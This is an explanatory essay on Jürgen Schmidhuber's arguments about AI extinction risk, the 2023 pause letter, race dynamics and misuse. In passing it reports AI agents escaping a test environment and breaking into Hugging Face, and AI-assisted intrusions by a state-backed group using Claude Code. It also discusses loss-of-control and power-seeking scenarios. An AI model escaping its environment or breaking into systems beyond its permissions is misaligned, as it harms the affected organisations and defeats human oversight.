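# Jürgen Schmidhuber on AI extinction risk and the 2023 debate

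## The 2023 debate and what Schmidhuber said in it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between large numbers of simple units. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that can retain information over long sequences. He and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published the main paper on LSTM in 1997, and it was the dominant technique for many language tasks in the 2010s. Schmidhuber has directed IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, and has headed the AI Initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia since 2021. According to his speaker biography at the conference organiser OMR, his main goal since the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter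 than himself, and then retire.

He also has a commercial stake in the subject. He formed the company NNAISENSE in 2014 and was its chief scientist in 2023, when it aimed to build the first practical general-purpose AI. By his own account, it had turned towards asset management by 2026. Its advisers have included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter that Schmidhuber argued against.

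### The warnings of spring 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who saw such a risk in AI were worried about two kinds of harm and often discussed them together. The first was misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance in war. The second was loss of control, in which an AI causes harm by pursuing aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct.

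The debate intensified with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue during the pause, while the laboratories and independent experts wrote shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

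The signatories' main argument was that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their creators, could understand or reliably control. They were worried about more than extinction, and asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or develop into nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. They thought a halt was possible because societies had held back from other technologies, such as human cloning and modification of the human germline.

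By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), the physicist John Hopfield, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Their reasons for signing varied. Hoang defended the letter in *AIs are out of (democratic) control* without mentioning extinction. He was concerned about misinformation, weak cybersecurity and an industry that no outside body inspects the way regulators inspect airlines or drug makers.

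Geoffrey Hinton, who had done as much as anyone to make neural networks work, did not sign. On 1 May, news broke that he had left Google. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because it can be hard to keep "bad actors" from using it. In interviews that week, Hinton said he had also changed his mind about how soon machines would become more intelligent than people. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) gave his reasoning. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it has a better learning algorithm than the brain does. AI systems can also copy what they have learned to one another almost at once.

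The first half of that argument is fairly loose, because how much a system knows is a poor guide to how well it reasons. The point about copying doesn't depend on the first half.

Hinton feared misuse of AI as well as loss of control. He expected people to use it to sway elections and wage wars, and said that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build robots to kill Ukrainians. He also described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power (Taylor, 2023). But around the time he told Reuters that he considered AI an existential risk, he called a halt to research "utterly unrealistic", according to Fox News. He and Schmidhuber agreed on that point.

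Bengio had changed his mind a little earlier. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before. He changed his position because AI had advanced faster than he expected, and systems could now trick people into believing they were talking to another human. He wanted time for researchers to understand these systems and for governments to write rules. At the end of May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" about his life's work (Pringle, 2023, *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*), and he asked governments to register and audit the companies that build such tools. He and Hinton later joined more than 850 public figures in urging a slowdown in the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task), according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders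 call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. But Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a single sentence ranking "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems. The sentence contains no remedy or timetable, so Hinton, who thought a pause was hopeless, could easily sign it, and so could chief executives who had no intention of pausing.

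### Schmidhuber's replies

Schmidhuber gave his views in at least four places that spring and summer. The earliest was *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, an opinion piece for Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting. In it he argued against the pause letter, while Hoang argued for it in a companion piece. Schmidhuber's article is undated, but Swissinfo published Hoang's on 14 April 2023, and the two link to each other. In May Schmidhuber spoke to *The Guardian*, in an interview that Fox News reported at length. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, then invited him to join a panel with the AI professor Raul Rojas, the ethicist Judith Simon and its own technology correspondent. The University of Hamburg announced the panel on 8 June. The longest of the four was a conversation on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, whose show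 notes VoiceRank reproduces.

| Date in 2023 | Outlet | Main claim or subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Swissinfo, opinion piece | Researchers, companies and governments will ignore the pause letter | Schmidhuber |
| May | *The Guardian*, interview | Nobody can stop AI, and nuclear bombs are the greater worry | Fox News |
| 8 June | Deutsche Welle, panel | Whether machines are "poised to take control" | University of Hamburg |
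| 15 June (recorded), August (released) | *Machine Learning Street Talk*, interview | People can channel AI but not stop it, and there is a strong bias towards AI that is good for humans | VoiceRank |

The Swissinfo article is narrower than its later reputation suggests. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss extinction or loss of control in it. He says he has signed letters about AI weapons in the past, but he thinks this one will fail, mainly because rival powers won't trust each other to stop. He adds that a moratorium would hurt Switzerland's competitiveness. Much of the rest is about ChatGPT's roots in his own laboratory's work. He compares ChatGPT to a politician who can talk fluently about any question but tends toward platitudes. He describes such systems as "not yet very good at thinking around many logical corners" but expects them to improve rapidly at this.

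When he spoke on the podcast, after the extinction statement, Schmidhuber had become blunter about the people behind the warnings. He found it "weird" that so many letters were coming out, and suggested that some of their writers were "just seeking attention", because AI dystopias draw a bigger audience than documentaries about AI in healthcare. This is a weak argument, because a person can want attention and still be right, and his "some" leaves unclear whom he meant. The charge also fits Bengio badly, since he had publicly described the experience as a loss of direction. It fits Hinton only a little better, since he gave up a senior post to speak.

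Schmidhuber was more careful elsewhere in the same interview. He granted that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". He supported research on alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend, but he doubted that anyone could fully control the goals of very advanced systems. He also described humankind as a possible stepping stone to spacefaring machine life with little interest in people. He thus held that AI would far outgrow its makers and that their control over it had limits, although newspapers presented him as the reassuring voice. He started from much the same premises as Hinton and Bengio but rejected their conclusion.

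### Fathers and godfathers

Most readers met Schmidhuber in 2023 as the "father of AI", a title that *The Guardian* used and Fox News repeated. It contrasted neatly in headlines with Hinton's title, the "godfather". Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* preserves the official announcement. The press soon began calling the three men godfathers. Schmidhuber's title went back to a 2016 headline in *The New York Times*, which predicted that AI, once mature, might call him "Dad".

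Mikio Braun joked in a post that *The Guardian* was "on a roll handing out meaningless titles". Schmidhuber has given the title "father of deep learning" to a Ukrainian mathematician, Alexey Ivakhnenko. The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* was more admiring, and described a guest lecture in Munich as a kind of academic rock star event, with a packed house and queues of students.

The coverage left Schmidhuber out of the argument among the other pioneers. In autumn 2023 Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued publicly about existential risk, and VentureBeat collected their posts. Ng accused large technology companies of "lying" about some of the risks to bring in rules that would crush smaller competitors. LeCun thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried but mistaken. Hinton replied to both. When Bengio described the split among experts to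 the journalist David Remnick in a WNYC Studios interview, he put LeCun on one side and Hinton and himself on the other.

This left a gap, because LeCun's views did not represent Schmidhuber's. LeCun argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, and he mocked the idea that superhuman AI was "just around the corner". Schmidhuber had been saying for years that he expected to live to see AIs much smarter than himself. Arguing against LeCun that such machines are near therefore does not answer Schmidhuber, who already agreed that they were.

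### The quarrel over credit

One likely reason for the distance is that Schmidhuber had spent years accusing these same colleagues of taking credit for other people's work. In a 2015 article, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he complained that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio "heavily cite each other" and neglect the pioneers of the field. At a conference the next year, he claimed that Ian Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks, in which two networks learn by competing, closely resembled his own work. Most of the community sided with Goodfellow. After the Turing Award, he wrote *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, a point-by-point attack on the official justification for the prize and the lecture the three winners published in 2021.

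Schmidhuber's best-known clash with Hinton was about backpropagation, the method a neural network uses to work out how much each connection contributed to an error and correct it. According to Analytics India Magazine, Hinton conceded that it was "completely wrong" to say he had invented the method, and said his main contribution was to show how networks could use it to learn internal representations. Schmidhuber dismissed the rest of the reply as a personal attack. LeCun told *The New York Times* that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition", and Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had not given a single example.

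When Hinton and Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a statement that Ciavarella reposted in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence*. This time he claimed priority for others, namely Ivakhnenko, the Japanese researcher Shun-Ichi Amari and, according to Fortune (2024), Paul Werbos.

This feud explains Schmidhuber's tone on AI risk better than it explains his position. The jibe about attention-seekers does sound like part of the feud, but he complains about LeCun as much as about Hinton and Bengio, and LeCun agreed with him about extinction risk. His ambition to build a machine smarter than himself is also decades older than the 2015 article. Whether he is right about who invented what has no bearing on whether a future AI would be safe.

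His business interests call for similar caution. He is chief scientist at the AI company NNAISENSE and directs a university's AI programme, so he has reasons to dislike a moratorium. But the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it is far from clear that it would have halted anything at NNAISENSE. Several people on the other side had more money at stake, including Musk, who signed the pause letter, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement.

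## Can the AI race be stopped?

Schmidhuber's most practical objection to the pause letter was that nobody would obey it. He made three arguments in his Swissinfo article, some much stronger than others.

Schmidhuber objected to the signatories' repeated use of "we", saying there is no "we" that everyone can identify with. Ten people asked what is good will give ten different opinions, he wrote, some of them incompatible. He therefore expected many researchers, companies and governments to ignore the letter completely. The signatories' fallback was for governments to impose a moratorium, but he said each great power would reason that if it stopped, a rival would carry on, "perhaps secretly gaining an advantage over us". He added that a moratorium would only hurt the competitiveness of Switzerland, which as of 2020 published far more papers per head at major AI conferences than any other country.

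The argument about "we" doesn't rule out a treaty, because countries with incompatible values can sign one if they all want to avoid the same outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons despite their deep disagreements. The Swiss argument applies only to a one-sided moratorium, since Switzerland would keep its place relative to other countries if they all observed it. Besides, a lead in conference papers doesn't depend on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

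Schmidhuber was not alone in raising the problem of suspicion between rivals. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, Andreas Krause, who chairs the ETH Zurich AI Center, doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze against such large commercial and strategic interests. He expected laboratories to continue covertly, making it even harder for outsiders to learn what data the models had been trained on and what flaws they had, in which case a failed pause could be worse than none.

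### "Cannot" and "should not"

In his interview with *The Guardian*, Schmidhuber predicted that countries with different goals won't join a moratorium, so "You cannot stop it". He also argued that nobody should try, since "in 95% of all cases", as Fox News quoted him, AI research is about making human lives longer, healthier and easier.

The recommendation could be right even if a pause were easy to arrange, so it needs separate support, and the 95% remark provides little. Schmidhuber cited no count to support the figure, which is also based on the purpose of the research, while people who fear loss of control worry about systems whose makers mean well. Even if only one project in a thousand caused a catastrophe, the good done by the other 999 might not make up for it. The signatories also wanted to halt only the training of the most powerful systems, which would have left most of the 95%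 unaffected.

A better argument for the same recommendation is that delay can do harm. If AI speeds up medical research, a six-month pause means that some treatments arrive six months later, and some patients die waiting. Hinton accepted something close to this. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes his tweet of 5 May 2023, in which he wrote that AI had "so much possible benefit" that development should continue, provided that "comparable resources" went into making it safe.

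### The race as a two-country game

A simple game can make the argument about rivals precise. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, with numbers invented for illustration.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies as well as to countries. Whatever the exact numbers, continuing is always the best reply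 if winning alone beats a joint pause and racing side by side beats falling behind.

Schmidhuber's word "secretly" suggests one way to change the result, which is to make cheating easier to detect. Suppose the two countries agree to pause, and each has a chance *p* of catching the other cheating early enough to resume its own work, in which case both end up with 1. A country that cheats can then expect a payoff of 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. That is less than the 3 from an honest pause if *p* is above one third, so verification can deter cheating without being perfect.

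The result also changes if both countries believe that whoever continues might lose control of its AI. Suppose that the chance of this is *q*, and that both countries score −10 if this happens. Continuing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 4 − 14*q*, which falls below 3 once *q* is more than about 7%. If the catastrophe scored 0, no worse than losing the race, *q* would have to be above 25%. Whether the race can be stopped therefore depends partly on how dangerous the racers think it is. Schmidhuber thought the danger was small, so it is not surprising that he also thought agreement was hopeless.

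Neither change rules out a race. If A is sure that B will continue, A still does better by continuing, at least if a second racer doesn't add to the danger. The game now has two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a joint race, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. A pause also requires both governments to believe in the danger, because a government that thinks *q* is close to zero will race, which gives its rival a reason to race too.

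The more often prominent people like Schmidhuber say that nobody can stop AI, the more each side in the race will expect the other to continue. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, complained about this "disturbing defeatism" in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He compared it to using psychological warfare to convince a country that it is bound to lose.

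### What Hinton and the signatories expected

Hinton's reason for not signing the pause letter was nearly the same as Schmidhuber's. If people in America stopped, he told CNN, people in China wouldn't, and "it's very hard to verify whether people are doing it". But in the same interview, reported in BigDataWire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says*, he was hopeful that China and the United States could agree to prevent machines from taking over, because that would be like a nuclear war, in which "we all lose".

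There is some tension here, since a shared fear of takeover would also be a reason to agree on a pause. Hinton could reply that in 2023 the fear was not yet widely shared and nobody had a good way to check compliance. He later went further than the pause letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the statement on superintelligence that he and Bengio backed in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe. Someone can sign such a call and still doubt that governments will listen.

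Bengio signed the pause letter because he wanted time for research and regulation to catch up, which doesn't mean he expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories as part of a course at MIT, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely, partly because companies don't trust one another to stop. The signatories mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and one of them thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

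The sample is small and may not be typical, but it supports what Tegmark told Albergotti six months after the letter, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask for one. His account alone would sound like an excuse made after the fact, but the MIT interviews took place within about two months of the letter, when it was too early to need one.

Many of the letter's supporters already believed it would fail, as Schmidhuber predicted. But he was wrong to doubt that it would have "any significant impact". Tegmark pointed to hearings in the US Senate and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He chose these examples himself, and ChatGPT would have attracted political attention without the letter, but the letter probably contributed.

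Tegmark also called China an "overhyped" problem. He said the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down harder on its technology companies than the US government had, and was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. Each government could therefore start by restraining its own companies out of self-interest, then negotiate with the others. As for cheating, he noted that very few companies make the necessary chips, and that the largest computing sites use megawatts of power and are visible from space.

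In the game's terms, he was saying that *p* is high, but he also gave a reason it might not stay high. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so he expected engineers eventually to build equally capable AI with far less hardware. Inspectors looking for giant data centres would then miss it. A verified pause may therefore be easier to arrange early than late, which is an argument against waiting for better evidence of danger.

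### After the letter

Schmidhuber's forecast was correct about the pause itself. No six-month halt followed, and companies released more powerful systems in each of the following years. But the request had no inspectors or penalties behind it, so we can't infer from the laboratories' refusal what they would have done under an agreement that had both.

By 2026 some AI companies were asking for the option to slow the race. In February, Stuart Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believed each chief executive of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive. That month Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June Anthropic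 said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

The next month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They accepted Schmidhuber's premise, writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. He had concluded that nobody could stop the race, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which would make the problem much smaller than one involving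 Schmidhuber's five great powers.

About 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by 28 July, according to a rough count using LinkedIn figures. Their employers also have something to gain, because only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing and verification rules they favour. Not everyone shares the fear that an agreement would depend on. The Internet Governance Project (2026), for instance, disputes the claim that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, would produce an autonomous, all-powerful system.

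OpenAI did then pause part of its work. In July, its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

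This is evidence against the strongest reading of "you cannot stop it", since a leading company held back, to its real disadvantage, while its main rival carried on. But the pause was short and partial, OpenAI decided for itself when to end it, and it was much less than a six-month halt across the industry.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments have also taken steps, although smaller ones. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. After Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White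 House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The quarrel over AI chips and export controls also continued.

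These talks suggest that rivals with different goals can agree on some things about AI. They are much weaker evidence that a pause is possible, because none of the agreements limits what either country may train or lets one inspect the other. An incident channel might build some trust, but it relies on each side to report its own accidents. Trump has also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that a fuller agreement would need to start with something all countries could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then add systems for verifying one another's commitments. Only that second stage would change the incentives to race, and it hasn't started.

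Broader efforts have the same gap. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month, but it has no deadlines or common risk limits. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

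National governments can act faster. In June the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Members of Congress have since made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of them yet law, the publication Transformer reported in December. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That is closer to what the pause letter's signatories wanted than anything on offer in 2023, but a US law alone could not hold back laboratories in China.

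## Nuclear weapons, misuse and the danger from people

Schmidhuber was relaxed about a race that nobody could stop because he thought nuclear weapons were far worse. In May 2023 he told *The Guardian* that the "old dangers of nuclear bombs" worried him much more than the "new little dangers of AI that we see now", Fox News reported. On the podcast in June he called the bomb "60 year old technology" that could wipe out civilisation within two hours, according to VoiceRank. Schmidhuber (2024) made almost the same comparison in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, at an event run by the Spanish bank BBVA, and the episode notes for Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) also mention hydrogen bombs.

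He also held that the danger in AI comes from the people who use it. According to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*, he told CNBC in 2018 that people should worry about beings who resemble them and share their goals, because such beings may cooperate or go to war. When a member of the BBVA audience asked how to prevent malicious uses of AI, he answered that nobody can. He said Russia and Ukraine were both putting AI into drones, for instance to spot camouflaged tanks, and neither country would give it up while its survival was at stake.

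Schmidhuber found this tolerable because he expected the victims to have the same technology. He told *The Guardian* that the tools that help "bad actors" can "also be used against the bad actors". He expanded on this in a Forbes interview with Hessie Jones that month, arguing that people who used a new weapon, from sticks and rocks to gunpowder and drones, soon faced opponents who had it too.

### Comparing AI with the bomb

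The comparison seems sound for the weapons of 2023. A drone that hunts for one face in a crowd is worrying, as Schmidhuber said, but a hydrogen bomb can destroy a city of ten million people in milliseconds. Bengio doesn't dispute this. When an interviewer asked him in January 2026 whether AI was a weapon of mass destruction, he replied, "Not now, but it could become", according to Business Today (2026).

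But the second-largest risk can still be large. A smoker who is more likely to die of heart disease than of lung cancer still has good reason to see a doctor about a cough.

Schmidhuber also limited his remark to dangers "that we see now", and in 2024 to AI weapons "currently visible on the horizon". This limit is especially important in his case because he expects AI to change enormously. In the same 2024 talk he said that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper over thirty years, and that people will then smile at how impressed everyone was by ChatGPT. If he is right, the weakness of today's AI weapons is poor evidence of how dangerous they will be in the 2050s.

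Some invented probabilities make the point clearer. Suppose that the danger of nuclear war stays level while the danger from AI grows.

| Chance of a catastrophe (invented) | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | All thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| AI | 1% | 5% | 15% | 20% |

The last column is one minus the chance of getting through all three decades safely. For AI that is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85), or about 20%. In the first decade nuclear war is five times as likely as an AI catastrophe, but AI is the greater danger over the whole period. If AI stayed at 1% per decade, its total would be only 3% and Schmidhuber's ranking would hold throughout. So the disagreement is about how fast the danger from AI will grow, and comparing today's drones with hydrogen bombs doesn't help settle that.

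The comparison also mixes up the end of civilisation with the end of humanity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and would kill everyone in one case out of a hundred. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%. If an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening but would kill everyone in one case out of five, the risk is 0.2%, twice as high. Survivors of a nuclear war would not face an enemy still working against them, as survivors of an AI catastrophe might.

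LeCun, like Schmidhuber, ranks nuclear weapons as a greater danger than AI. He considers an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, although he adds that any estimate is a wild guess. LeCun's ranking has better support because he doubts that superhuman AI is close, and Schmidhuber doesn't share that doubt. Hinton, who puts the AI risk at 10–20% and also calls such figures guesses, could accept LeCun's ranking without lowering his number.

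Hinton used the same analogy for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that the United States and China should cooperate. The signatories of the extinction statement also listed AI alongside nuclear war, without having to decide which was worse. In a poll of language-processing researchers cited by BigDataWire, 36% thought that AI with general abilities "could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". The poll shows that the worry was common among specialists, but it is little evidence of how strong the worry was, because "could" covers anything from one chance in a million to even odds.

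Even a correct ranking of the two dangers would be a poor guide to what to work on. Governments have spent decades building treaties, inspections and hotlines to contain nuclear weapons, so an extra researcher or diplomat may do more good on a newer problem. The dangers also overlap, since a military AI could misread a radar signal and lead a government to launch nuclear missiles in response.

### The weapons letters

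Schmidhuber didn't name the weapons letters he mentioned in his Swissinfo article, but he signed at least two. One is the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), in which founders of AI and robotics companies warned about weapons that could allow armed conflict "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They implored governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians from misuse. Hinton, Bengio and Schmidhuber's NNAISENSE co-founders also signed.

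The other is the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, whose signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Schmidhuber, NNAISENSE and Bengio all signed it. According to the institute (2018), more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had joined by the launch in July 2018.

It is less clear whether he signed the best-known letter of this kind, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* does not list Schmidhuber among the signatories, as it does Hinton and LeCun, but it gives only a small selection of more than 15,000 names.

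The reasoning behind these letters fits badly with his nuclear comparison. The 2015 signatories feared autonomous weapons partly because, unlike nuclear weapons, they require no rare or expensive materials, so they could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. A weapon that does less damage per use can still do more harm overall if many more people can get it. The 2018 signatories also stressed the difference from nuclear weapons and called preventing an arms race a high priority. Six years later, Schmidhuber said that "you can't really stop that arms race".

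He could reply that a pledge about his own conduct doesn't depend on what anyone else does, and that the war in Ukraine has since shown how governments behave when they are fighting for survival. That would explain the pledge but not the 2017 letter, an appeal to governments to do what he now thinks they won't.

Hinton suggested in 2023 that an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 might be a good first step. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the convention had not prevented what investigators believed were chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018. But its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, so a treaty can be well worth having even if it doesn't prevent every attack.

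### Does defence keep pace?

If misuse can't be prevented, a lot depends on Schmidhuber's claim that victims can fight back with the same tools. Defenders would need AI about as good as the attackers', and they would need to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. They would also need to be able to afford the defence, because one that costs a thousand times as much as the attack will eventually fail, however good the technology is.

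This is easiest to see in computer security. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good AI tools that find flaws independently of each other. The next table, again with invented numbers, lists how many flaws the attackers find and can still use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 80% in time |
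|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

The middle column supports Schmidhuber's position. Both sides improve equally, but the attackers have almost no flaws left to exploit because the defenders have already found nearly all of them. In the right-hand column, better tools hardly help the defenders because they can't make repairs quickly enough. 21 flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one.

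Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, worries about "class breaks", in which an attacker who defeats one system can defeat every other system of the same kind. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) was particularly concerned about physical machines such as robots for this reason. Stopping a class break requires fixing every copy of the software, including copies their owners have forgotten about.

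The evidence from 2025 partly supports Schmidhuber. In August, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at a cost of only about $150 per task. However, someone still has to install such repairs.

Attackers were getting the same benefit. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the attack. Attackers and defenders therefore used the same model, but the defence came too late for the organisations whose data had already been stolen.

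In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that hurried patches can themselves cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Small hospitals have less money and expertise than the agency, so they will probably have trouble keeping up too.

Schmidhuber supports open-source AI, and his company's motto is "AI for all". Giving everyone the best model would help defenders but also attackers, who can often move faster. If a laboratory lets defenders use its strongest model first, they have time to fix weaknesses. That may protect people better, but it means keeping the model from everyone else for a while.

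Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A company can update its computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months, and an attacker may need only one successful release. The question is then whether AI would make such an attack easier.

Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The participants then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce.

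This result is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but less so about trained biologists or later models. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons risk, which covers known types of weapon. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

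The trial also supports Schmidhuber's conclusion more than his argument. Most participants failed because laboratory work is difficult, and no defender had to use AI to stop them. If AI or better equipment removed that difficulty, people would need a defence that doesn't yet exist.

### Harm that nobody intends

Schmidhuber also gave an example of harm that nobody intends. In his 2024 talk, he described an airbag that goes off at the wrong moment and traps a driver whose car has landed in a river. Countries require airbags anyway because they save many more lives than they take, and he expects governments to judge AI in the same way.

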